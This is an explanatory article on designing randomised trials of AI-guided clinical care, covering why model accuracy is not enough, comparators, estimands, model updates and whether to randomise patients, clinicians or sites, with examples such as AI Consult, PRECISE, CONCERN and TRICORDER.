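# Designing randomised trials of AI-guided clinical care

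## What a trial of AI-guided care tests, and why accuracy is not enough

In a randomised trial of AI-guided care, run in ordinary clinics and hospitals, chance decides which patients receive care guided by an AI model and which receive care without it. Investigators then compare how the two groups fare. The model may be a formula that turns blood pressure and laboratory results into a risk score, or a large language model that comments on a clinician's notes. The trial tests the whole *model-triggered workflow*, including the model, the people who respond to it and what the hospital asks them to do. This workflow is a sequence of care that starts when the model's output meets a set condition.

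Randomisation means assigning patients, clinicians or whole hospitals to one form of care or the other by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. The control group does not receive the AI-guided care, so its results show what would have happened without it. An endpoint is an outcome that the investigators measure in the same way in both groups, such as death within 30 days, and the main conclusion is based on the primary endpoint. Registration means entering the design in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, ideally before the first patient joins. This makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result or change an endpoint unnoticed.

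### From the data to the patient

Developers usually report a model's accuracy, which is how closely its output on stored records matches what happened to the patients. Accuracy alone does not help a patient. Staff also have to enter the data, the model has to produce an output, the software has to show it to someone, that person has to respond, the response has to change the treatment, and the change has to benefit the patient.

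In an invented example, a hospital's model pages a nurse when a patient's risk score reaches a *threshold*, the score at or above which the workflow starts. Of 100 patients heading for a sudden decline, 10 have no recent vital signs charted, so the model has no data to work with. It flags 80 of the other 90, which would be an excellent result in a published study. Twenty of those pages reach a phone in a locker or arrive when the patient is already collapsing. In 20 of the remaining 60 cases, the nurse has had four false alarms that night, glances at the page and carries on. Of the 40 patients who get a visit, half were already receiving everything the doctor would have ordered. Treatment changes for the other 20, and the change saves two of them.

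If the model were perfect, it would flag all 90, and if the later links held as before, the number of people saved would rise from 2 to 2.25. If the model stayed the same but the nurse acted on every page that arrived in time, the number would rise to 3. These figures are made up, but the same multiplication applies to any such system, and the model's accuracy is only one of the factors.

Real systems have failed at several of these links. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta checked a sepsis model in *silent mode*, which means running it on live patients without showing its output to anyone giving care. In 4 of 25 test cases, vital signs were missing, the record system had filled the gaps with zeros, and the model had classified the patients anyway. Measuring accuracy on a clean research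 dataset would not have revealed this fault, which the team fixed before the trial began.

The choice of threshold also matters, because summaries of accuracy often average over all possible thresholds, while nurses receive alerts at only one. The Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into Epic Systems' widely used health record, combines 31 clinical measures into a number from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Stanford Hospital set its alert at 65. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), precision and recall at that threshold were both 20%. About four in five alerts concerned patients who did not deteriorate within the period the hospital cared about, and the alerts missed about four in five of the patients who did.

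An accurate tool can fail because it does not fit into clinicians' routines, and the clearest example is TRICORDER, a British trial of a stethoscope with built-in AI for detecting heart disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Practices with the stethoscope recorded new heart failure diagnoses at 0.94 times the rate of the others, a difference well within chance. After 12 months, 70% of the practices that had received the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the study, said that extra steps in routine care and poor integration with the health record had limited the device's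 impact "despite its diagnostic accuracy".

### How few systems have outcome trials

Most medical AI reaches the market without evidence of how it affects patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results. Three (0.2%) had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. In 28 of the 34 trials, the primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for benefit.

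These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials by following links to ClinicalTrials.gov in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed trials that universities ran after clearance. One error runs the other way, since 4 of the 34 "prospective" trials turned out on closer reading to be retrospective. Still, the undercount would have to be enormous to change the overall conclusion, and the law gives companies little reason to run more trials. Most of these devices came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a new trial in patients.

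Cardiology has more trials of AI-guided care than most fields, and Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*. Their search, last updated in April 2026, found 31 randomised trials. These covered nearly 1.7 million patients, but 92% of the patients were in one trial, TRICORDER, and the median trial had only 455.

Twenty-two of the 31 trials reported a significant benefit on the primary endpoint. They mostly measured the speed of a scan, the number of diagnoses or some other step in care. Only three used what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint, meaning death, a new vascular event such as a stroke, or the return of a disease. The reviewers judged the risk of bias, meaning the risk that a trial's design or conduct had distorted its result, to be low in 7 trials, of some concern in 15 and high in 9. The most common problem was that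 patients and clinicians knew who had the AI, which can affect both the rest of the care and the measurement of the outcome. Four trials gave no registration number, and the reviewers could not find them in any registry.

Those three trials with hard endpoints all found a benefit. Taiwanese investigators randomised 15,965 hospital patients to test alerts from a model that interprets electrocardiograms. Deaths within 90 days occurred at 0.83 times the control rate (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). In a Chinese trial of 21,603 stroke patients, decision support based on brain imaging cut new vascular events by about a quarter. Some AI-guided workflows therefore do improve patient outcomes, but nobody can tell which ones from the accuracy of the model.

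### Why a before-and-after comparison is weaker

Hospitals often evaluate a system without a control group, comparing the months after it goes live with the months before. Thomas Nahass and colleagues did this at RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, in an evaluation of the Epic Deterioration Index published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. When a patient's score entered the highest band, the software notified the hospital's rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who come to the bedside. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system arrived. The response team was called out in 37.5% of hospital stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

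The fall in deaths is large, and if the alerts caused it, we would expect bedside visits to rise, as they did. But much else was changing. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the group was still installing the Epic health record, with completion due in October 2024. The hospitals also trained their staff on the index, and Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical and quality officer and a co-author of the study, as saying that the project showed the need to organise the response teams. The researchers attributed the fall in deaths to the combination of education, awareness, alerts and notifications.

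The patients had also changed. The raw percentages imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the published figure, adjusted for patients' measured risk, is 18%. Part of the raw improvement therefore seems to have come from a less sick group of patients, and adjustment can only remove measured differences. The definition of "high risk" creates another problem. Patients counted as high risk if their score passed a threshold, and the score depends partly on vital signs and nursing assessments that staff enter. If nurses chart more often after a training campaign, more moderately ill people will cross the threshold at some point in their stay, which lowers the death rate among "high-risk" patients even if nobody lives longer.

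A control group from the same months would have had the same new record system, winter infections and charting habits. If the hospitals had randomly chosen which wards got the notifications first, a difference in deaths between the wards would have been much harder to attribute to other causes. An earlier trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, which also sent deterioration alerts to a rapid response team, did have a control group. Becker's Hospital Review's *Real-Time Alerts on Patient Deterioration Do Not Improve Patient Care* reports that 17.8% of patients in the alert group went to intensive care, against 18.2% of controls. That trial tested a different alert in a different hospital, so it doesn't refute the New Jersey result, but it shows how small the difference can be when there is a control group.

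### AI Consult and PRECISE

Two recent randomised trials show what the alternative involves. The first tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 primary care clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. AI Consult, a large language model inside the clinics' electronic record, checks what the officer has written and returns advice, with a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham, where several of the investigators work, calls it one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative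 AI improves outcomes for patients.

The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the AI. Adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups drew on the clinics very unevenly. A single clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The investigators concluded that the tool was safe, that it had not reduced treatment failure, and that any benefit was probably modest.

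The secondary results suggest that the tool changed what officers wrote more than what they prescribed, which may help to show where its effect faded. An expert panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those consultations, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The odds that a reviewer found the recorded treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times those in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in whether patients got the right antibiotics, although that comparison included only a few hundred patients with fever and could have missed a real effect.

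PRECISE, the second trial, tests an alert about which fluid to give by drip for sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to an infection. Nearly all patients with sepsis get either normal saline or a "balanced" solution, whose salts are closer to those of blood. Decades of trials have found no consistent difference in deaths between the two. The Emory investigators suspect that the choice matters for a subgroup of patients, and that averaging over all patients obscures this. Their model sorts patients into four groups by temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. Patients in Group D have low blood pressure but otherwise normal signs, and in earlier data they died less often on balanced fluid. When a clinician orders saline for a Group D patient in the intervention group, an alert suggests switching, which the clinician can refuse to do.

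Accuracy in the usual sense hardly applies here, because no blood test or later event can confirm that a patient belonged to Group D. The group exists only as the algorithm defines it. The Emory team could check that the health record did the calculation correctly, and after the repair to the missing values it did so in all 25 cases. Whether the calculation is worth doing depends on whether patients live longer when clinicians see the alert, so *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial*, a 2024 protocol, names death in hospital within 30 days as the primary outcome.

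The trial began in six hospitals in June 2024 and paused for about five months that winter because of a national shortage of intravenous fluid. Morrison and colleagues report that 2,012 patients were randomised, 1,030 of them to the alert group, and that clinicians dismissed 26.3% of the 1,378 alerts. As of early December 2026, the investigators had not published a comparison of deaths between the two groups.

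## Stating the question, the comparator and the effect to be estimated

A trial question has to specify the patients, the care each group receives, the outcome, and when investigators will measure it. "Does AI prevent deaths on hospital wards?" specifies almost none of this. The answer could depend on the model, how quickly nurses respond to it, and what care the control patients receive.

In an invented example, the ward-alert trial, a model scores every adult on a hospital's general wards once an hour, from 0 to 100, for the risk of sudden decline. Investigators randomly assign each ward to the alert group or the control group. On alert wards, a score of 70 or more triggers a page to a rapid-response nurse, who should reach the bedside within 30 minutes. On control wards, the software computes the same score but hides it from everyone giving care. Staff there look after patients as they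 did before the trial and can still call the nurse themselves. The primary endpoint is death from any cause within 30 days of the first time a patient's score reaches 70. Investigators count follow-up in both groups from that moment, called the *index time*.

The question is then whether paging a rapid-response nurse for adults on general wards whose score reaches 70 reduces deaths within 30 days, compared with giving usual care and keeping the score hidden.

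### Describing the workflow so that another hospital could repeat it

To copy the trial, a second hospital would also need to know the model's version (3.1, for example), its inputs and the rule for missing data. The inputs here are age, the latest vital signs and any blood results from the past 24 hours. The rule might be that the software issues no score for a patient without a full set of vital signs from the past eight hours. This would avoid the fault that the Emory team found in silent mode, where zeros had replaced missing values, but patients whose vital signs nobody has charted would get no alert.

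The response to an alert needs the same detail. In the ward-alert trial, the page shows the bed number and the score. The nurse examines the patient, agrees any change of treatment with the ward doctor and records the visit. After each page, the software sends no further pages about that patient for 12 hours. Every rapid-response nurse attends a one-hour training session before the alerts start. Changing any of these details could change the result. If a hospital lowered the threshold to 50, for instance, the same nurses would receive many more pages and might reach fewer patients in time.

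A large language model needs a fuller description than a risk formula because its output also depends on written instructions and settings. For AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues specify the May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer and a temperature of 0.1, which keeps answers nearly the same between runs. The software automatically sent the model what the clinical officer had entered, after removing anything that identified the patient. Green, yellow and red signals showed how serious a problem was. The team published the full instructions, including the rules for each colour. Penda also offers other institutions a working demonstration copy, which costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host.

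The description should also include training and encouragement. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on an earlier study of an almost identical tool at Penda, in which the effect grew after an induction period with active efforts to get clinicians to use it. In the later randomised trial, the investigators added no incentives or enforcement to promote use. The two studies differ in design and outcomes, so we can't tell how much the encouragement matters. But a clinic that installed the software without it would be adopting only part of what the earlier study tested.

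### SPIRIT-AI, and how completely trials report its items

Investigators set out these details in the protocol, the trial's written plan. SPIRIT is the standard checklist of what a protocol should contain. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 15 items for AI, known as SPIRIT-AI. They surveyed 103 people, including clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, regulators and patients, then held a meeting where an item needed 80% of the votes to pass. The item on poor or missing input data got 73% at first, and passed with 97% after the group reworded it. The group had little experience to draw on, since only seven trials of AI in healthcare had published results by then.

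*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced the general 2013 checklist with 34 renumbered items and a diagram for the schedule of enrolment and assessments. None of the 34 items is specific to AI, so investigators still need SPIRIT-AI as well, although its item numbers refer to the 2013 checklist.

SPIRIT-AI does not seem to have been updated since 2020. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes complete reporting of health research, keeps a register called *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials*. In April 2026, the register listed no new version for AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, still cites the 2020 list.

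*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) checked how far 21 protocols and 19 published trials followed the AI items. The counts for the protocols are below, with where each item fits best in SPIRIT 2025.

| What the protocol should state | SPIRIT 2025 item | Protocols that stated it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| That the intervention involves AI, and the type of model | 1a, 1b | 21 |
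| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 1a, 1b | 21 |
| Purpose and users within the clinical pathway | 9a | 21 |
| Existing evidence for the model | 9a | 18 |
| Equipment, software and other requirements at each site | 13 | 20 |
| Which patients are eligible | 14a | 20 |
| Which input data are eligible, such as a minimum scan quality | 14a | 2 |
| Version of the model | 15a | 11 |
| How staff or software obtain and select the input data | 15a | 15 |
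| What happens when input data are poor or missing | 15a | 2 |
| Whether people handle the input data, and the expertise they need | 15a | 14 |
| The model's output | 15a | 20 |
| How the output contributes to decisions, including any thresholds | 15a | 21 |
| Plans to find and analyse the model's errors | 17 | 5 |
| Whether and how others can get access to the model or code | 6 | 3 |

Overall, the protocols covered 68% of the items and the published trials 65%. Nearly every team explained what its AI was for, but only 2 of the 21 protocols explained how bad data would be handled. Just over half the protocols stated the model version, as did 12 of the 19 published trials.

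Some of the gaps are understandable, because seven of the protocols came out before 2021, when SPIRIT-AI was at most a few months old. The review also covers only primary care, and 15 of its 40 articles concern tools that patients use themselves, so the figures may not hold for hospital alerts. Even so, a reader could not reproduce most of these interventions from their published descriptions.

### Choosing the comparator

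The *comparator* is the care the control group receives, and it determines what a difference between the groups means. In 35 of the 40 articles that Zhong and colleagues reviewed, the comparator was usual care. In the other five, the control group got no treatment or the intervention at a later date.

Usual care is a suitable comparator for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole package. But usual care varies from place to place. Under SPIRIT 2025, investigators should explain why they chose the comparator and describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. Penda's clinics already had regular audits, peer review and feedback on performance. Agweyu and colleagues think this probably left them less room for improvement than a clinic with fewer resources would have. A finding at Penda of no benefit over usual care therefore doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

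Many hospitals already use a simple risk score that nurses add up from vital signs. Investigators can keep that score in the control group and test whether the AI model does better. They should then set the two thresholds to produce about the same number of pages a day, because otherwise the model might do better merely by paging nurses more often. The model and the simple score will flag different patients, so comparing deaths after an alert would mean comparing different kinds of patient. One solution is to compute both scores in both groups and follow everyone who crosses either threshold.

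Another comparator is the same response without the model. In the ward-alert trial, the rapid-response nurse could make the same number of extra visits on the control wards, but to patients the ward nurses nominate. If deaths fell equally in both groups, the benefit would come from the extra nursing, and the hospital could do without the software. This test is demanding, and it is expensive because the hospital has to staff the response on every ward.

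*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the two groups differ only in their access to the AI, without extra training or a better interface for one group. The AI Consult trial came close to this, since officers in the control group used the same electronic record with the AI feature switched off. The recommendation fits less well when an alert sends a nurse to the patient, because the visit is how the alert is supposed to help. If both groups received the same visits, the trial would no longer show whether the alert and the visit together save lives. To measure both the combined effect and the effect of each part, investigators need more than two groups.

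### What a third arm separates

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at UPMC, a health system based in Pennsylvania. The trial uses a model that estimates a patient's risk of an opioid overdose over the next three months. The software recalculates this score weekly and classes a patient as high-risk above a fixed cut-off, the 92.5th percentile of scores in the model's training data. The investigators randomised 181 primary care practices to three groups, or arms: usual care, a risk flag, or the flag plus "nudges".

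The flag appears at the side of the patient's record and does not interrupt the clinician. The nudges do interrupt, but the clinician can dismiss any of them. One offers an order for naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose, and the clinician has to opt out to avoid prescribing it. Others ask for a written reason when the clinician starts a new opioid, orders a high dose, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative.

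If prescribing is safer with the flag alone than under usual care, the information has changed what clinicians do. If it is safer still with the nudges, prompting adds something once clinicians know the risk. A two-arm trial comparing the flag plus nudges with usual care could not have separated these effects. A health system could then have burdened its doctors with pop-ups when the flag alone would have worked as well.

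When they planned the trial, Gellad and colleagues assumed that 12% of high-risk patients would have a naloxone prescription under usual care, 17.3% with the flag and 20.7% with the nudges, so they expected the flag alone to produce about 60% of the gain. Their main comparison is between the nudges arm and usual care. They calculated that 800 patients would give them an 81% chance of detecting the expected difference (the trial's power). The smaller difference between the two alert arms will be harder to detect. They expect results by mid-2027.

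The model selects the patients in all three arms. Even in a usual-care practice, a patient enters the trial at the visit where an alert would have appeared. This makes the arms comparable, but the trial cannot show whether the model was necessary. In the team's earlier work on Medicare records, a common rule based on high opioid doses missed 70% to 90% of the people who went on to overdose, while the top risk groups in the team's own models included more than 90% of overdoses. This is strong evidence that the models predict better, but testing whether better prediction leads to safer prescribing would take a fourth arm in which the simple dose rule triggered the same nudges.

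### The effect to be estimated

After choosing the groups, investigators still have to say which effect they mean. An *estimand* is an exact statement of it, in five parts. For the ward-alert trial these could be:

- **Population:** adults on general wards whose score reaches 70 for the first time during their stay.
- **Treatments compared:** a page to the rapid-response nurse, or usual care with the score hidden.
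- **Outcome:** death from any cause within 30 days of that first crossing.
- **Summary measure:** the difference between the groups in the percentage of patients who die.
- **Later events:** every patient counts in the group of the ward where the first crossing happened, even if the nurse ignores the page, arrives late, or the patient moves to another ward.

The last part makes this the effect of *offering* the workflow, lapses included. An *intention-to-treat analysis* estimates this effect by keeping all patients in the group they were randomised to. A hospital considering buying the system should care most about this effect, because its own nurses will also miss pages.

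The designers of the system may also want to know its effect when people follow it. Comparing patients whom nurses reached in time with those they didn't can mislead, because nurses go first to the patients who look sickest. The patients they reach could die more often even if every visit helps.

A better method starts from the randomised comparison. Suppose that offering the alerts lowers deaths by 1.2 percentage points. The nurse reaches 60% of patients within 30 minutes on the alert wards and 20% on the control wards, where staff called for other reasons. The alerts have therefore caused a prompt visit for an extra 40% of patients. If they helped nobody else, the whole reduction must have come from that 40%, and the effect among them is:

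1.2 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 3.0 percentage points

Statisticians call this the complier-average causal effect. The calculation is wrong if the page helps in some other way. For example, a nurse who arrives after 40 minutes may still save a life, or a ward nurse who learns of the page may act before anyone arrives. Some of the 1.2 points then comes from patients outside the 40%, and the estimate of 3.0 is too high. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore makes intention-to-treat the main analysis and the complier effect a secondary check.

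In the AI Consult trial, "following" the advice is much harder to define. Officers often followed it only in part, and a little of it was unsafe or inappropriate, so following all of it would not be ideal care. The expert panel judged officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be justified in only 28.4% of cases, which suggests that better use of the tool might have achieved more. The trial's "per-protocol" analysis gave the same odds ratio as the main analysis, but it does not show whether better use would have helped, because it excluded patients treated by officers from the wrong group and kept those whose officers had ignored the advice.

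When a trial randomises whole wards, investigators also have to specify whether the estimand is the average effect over patients or over wards. If the alerts work mainly on large wards, the average over patients will be larger. Researchers registered a consensus statement on estimands for such trials with the EQUATOR Network in 2024, and it was still in preparation in April 2026.

The team can check whether the question is specific enough by writing the conclusion before the trial starts and leaving the result blank. For example, "Among adults whose score reached 70, assignment to paging changed the proportion who died within 30 days by ___ percentage points, compared with usual care, over the study period." The conclusion should also name the model and hospitals it covers. If the team cannot fill in everything except the result, the question is still too vague.

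### When the model changes

The simplest policy is to freeze the model, its instructions, settings and threshold for the whole trial. If any of these change, the result is an average over several interventions, some of which may no longer exist when the trial is published.

A team may have to update the model during the trial, for example when it finds a dangerous fault. In the ward-alert trial, the new version should go live on all wards at the same time, including the control wards where the score is hidden. If only the alert wards got it, and it gave slightly higher scores, patients who were less sick would enter the trial there and the groups would no longer be comparable. The team should run the new version in silent mode before it goes live, and later check whether the trial's result differs before and after the change. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends dated protocol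 versions that list each change and the reason for it, and the team can log model versions in the same way.

Some models keep learning from new data, so there is no fixed version to test. Cruz Rivera and colleagues left such models out of SPIRIT-AI because they knew of no concrete examples in healthcare. Investigators testing one would have to treat the updating procedure as part of the intervention and describe what data it uses, how often it runs and who can stop it.

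Many teams do not control the model. Penda used GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial interface and could not keep a copy, and a vendor can retire such a model mid-trial. Before enrolling anyone, investigators should ask the vendor to state in writing how long the version will stay available. If that is not long enough for the trial, the protocol should either name a replacement and the test it must pass, or say that enrolment will stop. The surrounding software can change too. Gellad and colleagues planned to measure prescribing after six months but cut this to four because of an unexpected change of health record system in September 2025.

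Trials need to identify the model version exactly, even when it is frozen. Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April, before a May release could have existed. Either the date is wrong or the model changed early in the trial. Storing the vendor's version identifier with every output would show which version produced it.

Agweyu and colleagues call their result "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability", and expect newer models to reason better and filter out more unsafe advice. They are probably right, but much of the advice in their trial was already good and officers often didn't follow it, so a better model might change little for patients. Staff may also respond differently as they get used to the alerts. A clinic with a newer version can at least run it in silent mode, measure how often it raises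 a red alert and how often experts agree with it, and compare these figures with the trial's. If they are close and the rest of the workflow is the same, the old result is still a reasonable guide, but a version that raises twice as many alerts is a different intervention and needs new evidence.

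## Choosing whether to randomise patients, clinicians or sites

The investigators in the ward-alert trial randomly chose which wards would page the rapid-response nurse. They could instead have randomised whole hospitals or individual patients. If they had randomised patients, two people in neighbouring beds, both with a score of 75, might have been in different groups. The *unit of randomisation* is whatever investigators randomly assign to a group. When the unit is a clinician, a ward or a hospital, the patients who share it form a *cluster*.

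Randomising smaller units gives more precise results. Assigning 2,000 patients one at a time balances the groups far better than assigning 20 wards of 100 patients, because wards differ in their staff and in how sick their patients are. But smaller units also put the two groups side by side, so the care of one group can affect the care of the other.

### How one group's care affects the other's

A doctor who gets several alerts about prescribing antibiotics for colds may stop doing it for all patients, including those in the control group. This is *contamination*, the exposure of the control group to the intervention or to what clinicians learned from it. Suppose the alerts cut wrong prescriptions from 30% to 20%, and doctors carry half of the improvement over to their control patients. The control group's rate falls to 25%, so the trial measures a difference of 5 percentage points instead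 of the true 10. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients.

Contamination can occur even if each clinician belongs to only one group, because a nurse who never sees an alert can pick up new habits by talking to a colleague who does.

Competition for staff and beds can instead make the alerts look more effective than they are. Suppose one rapid-response nurse covers a whole hospital, and without alerts 50 patients would die in each half of the wards. The alerts prevent 4 deaths on the wards that use them, but they keep the nurse so busy that calls from the control wards wait longer, and 2 more patients die there. The difference between the two groups is 6 deaths (46 against 52), although the alerts saved only 2 lives across the hospital.

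The trial can also change how much work the alerts create. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, study how a trial's design affects the people making the decisions. One of their simulations limits a judge's capacity for positive predictions to a fifth of cases. Nurses can also respond to only so many alerts. If the trial hides half of them, a nurse who gets 10 pages a shift may answer them all, but might not manage the 20 that would come once the hospital switched the system on for everyone.

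### Patients and single decisions

Randomising individual patients gives the best protection against chance differences between the groups. The same clinicians treat both groups, so differences in skill largely cancel out, and the trial needs fewer patients than it would if it randomised clinicians or sites.

PRECISE, the sepsis trial at Emory, randomises individual patients. After seeing several alerts, a doctor there could easily start ordering balanced fluid for everybody, even if they couldn't sort patients by four vital signs as the model does. If many doctors did that, the two groups would receive much the same fluid, and their death rates would differ little even if the choice of fluid affected survival.

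Contamination is less of a worry when the alert goes to a separate team. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* describes the Barnes-Jewish trial, which covered 571 patients on eight medical units. The software sent alerts about some patients to the rapid response team and hid the alerts about the others. Ward nurses can learn something from watching the team, but less than they would from receiving the alerts themselves.

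Some trials assign each decision separately, so a patient could have AI-guided care on Monday and usual care on Thursday. This suits an outcome that depends on a single decision, such as whether a doctor read a scan correctly. It doesn't suit death within 30 days, because researchers couldn't tell which of the many decisions about the patient's care to attribute the death to.

### Clinicians

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers because AI Consult works through the officer. The investigators thought officers could not realistically switch the tool on for one patient and off for the next without carrying over what they had learned. Each officer therefore stayed in one arm for the whole trial, across all shifts, and patients belonged to the arm of the officer who saw them.

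Randomising clinics would have done more to prevent contamination, but Penda had only 16 in the trial, and the busiest supplied 16% of the patients. The results of whichever arm included that clinic would have depended heavily on how it performed that spring. The trial instead randomised 103 officers, so no single officer had as much influence on the results.

The drawback was that officers from both arms worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, although each saw patients alone and the tool opened only for logins in the intervention arm. The investigators expect any contamination to have pulled the result towards no effect. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool, causing 45 recorded violations. These were about 1% of the control group's consultations, too few to hide much of an effect. Learning between colleagues is harder to measure,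 but officers often didn't follow even the alerts they received themselves, so second-hand advice probably changed even less.

Patients can also cross between arms. In the Kenyan trial, 306 patients (2.9% of those recruited) saw officers from both arms, for reasons such as a change of shift, and the investigators excluded them. This is a minor problem in a clinic, but on a hospital ward, where a patient may meet a dozen doctors and nurses in a week, it would happen to almost everyone, so randomising clinicians would make little sense.

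Randomising clinicians also reduces statistical power. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients who each have a different clinician. The trial therefore has to enrol more patients, by a factor called the design effect.

### Wards and whole sites

When a team of clinicians shares its patients, the ward is often the smallest unit that can be randomised while keeping the trial groups separate. The CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, randomised wards to test an early-warning system based on nurses' behaviour. When nurses worry about a patient, they check on them more often and write more about them, sometimes well before the vital signs change. The model uses these patterns to place a green, yellow or red mark beside the patient's name, where both nurses and doctors can see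 it.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, explain that they did not randomise patients or clinicians because clinicians move around the hospital. They planned instead to randomise 86 units, including intensive care units, at four hospitals in two health systems in New York and Massachusetts. Staff on the intervention units had about 30 minutes of training. Anyone on a control unit who added the score column to their own screen would see only grey marks that carried no information.

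The results cover 74 units and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients on the intervention units died in hospital, against 0.95% on the control units, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Peter Liu's summary for JournalFeed gives the originally published adjusted hazard ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), which means the risk of death at any given moment in hospital was about 36% lower with the system.

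*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected ratio for length of stay of 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), so stays were about 4% shorter. The original publication reported a larger effect, with a ratio of 0.91.

The fall in deaths is remarkably large for an intervention that adds a coloured mark to a list. Other trials offer little support for an effect of this size. When Yin and colleagues pooled trials of predictive alerts outside intensive care, the odds ratio for death was 1.22, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31. CONCERN was not in that pool because it mixed intensive care with ordinary wards. The pooled interval includes both substantial benefit and serious harm, so the result doesn't contradict CONCERN either.

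Trial results could be biased if intervention and control units compete for the same intensive care beds. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, patients in the intervention group had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Earlier transfers may be how the system saved lives. But units in both groups sent patients to intensive care in the same hospitals. If beds were short, an early transfer from an intervention unit could have delayed one from a control unit, and the trial would then have overstated the benefit. Nothing shows that this happened, but how full intensive care was when control patients died would be worth checking.

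Randomising smaller physical units, such as beds rather than wards, carries a greater risk of bias. In CoMET, a trial of a predictive monitoring display, investigators randomly assigned beds to have the display on or off. Yin and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high because clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to beds with the display. Moving patients to another ward takes more effort than moving them along a corridor, but investigators who randomise wards should still record every transfer.

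If wards share doctors or a response team, the trial may have to randomise whole hospitals. General practices are also natural units to randomise, and TRICORDER and the opioid trial at UPMC each had about 200. Few investigators can recruit that many hospitals, and in a trial with only a handful, one unusual hospital can decide the result.

### Sites that switch over time

In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every site starts without the tool and ends with it, and investigators randomise the order in which sites switch. Hospitals often like this design because they all get the tool eventually and technicians can install it one site at a time. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, VITAL-MD, a trial in several South Korean hospitals.

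Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, planned a stepped wedge design and noted that most earlier studies of such systems had used before-and-after comparisons. A stepped wedge is stronger because investigators can compare a hospital that has switched to the new system with others that have not yet switched in the same month. They can also compare each hospital with itself before the switch, which removes the effect of lasting differences between hospitals.

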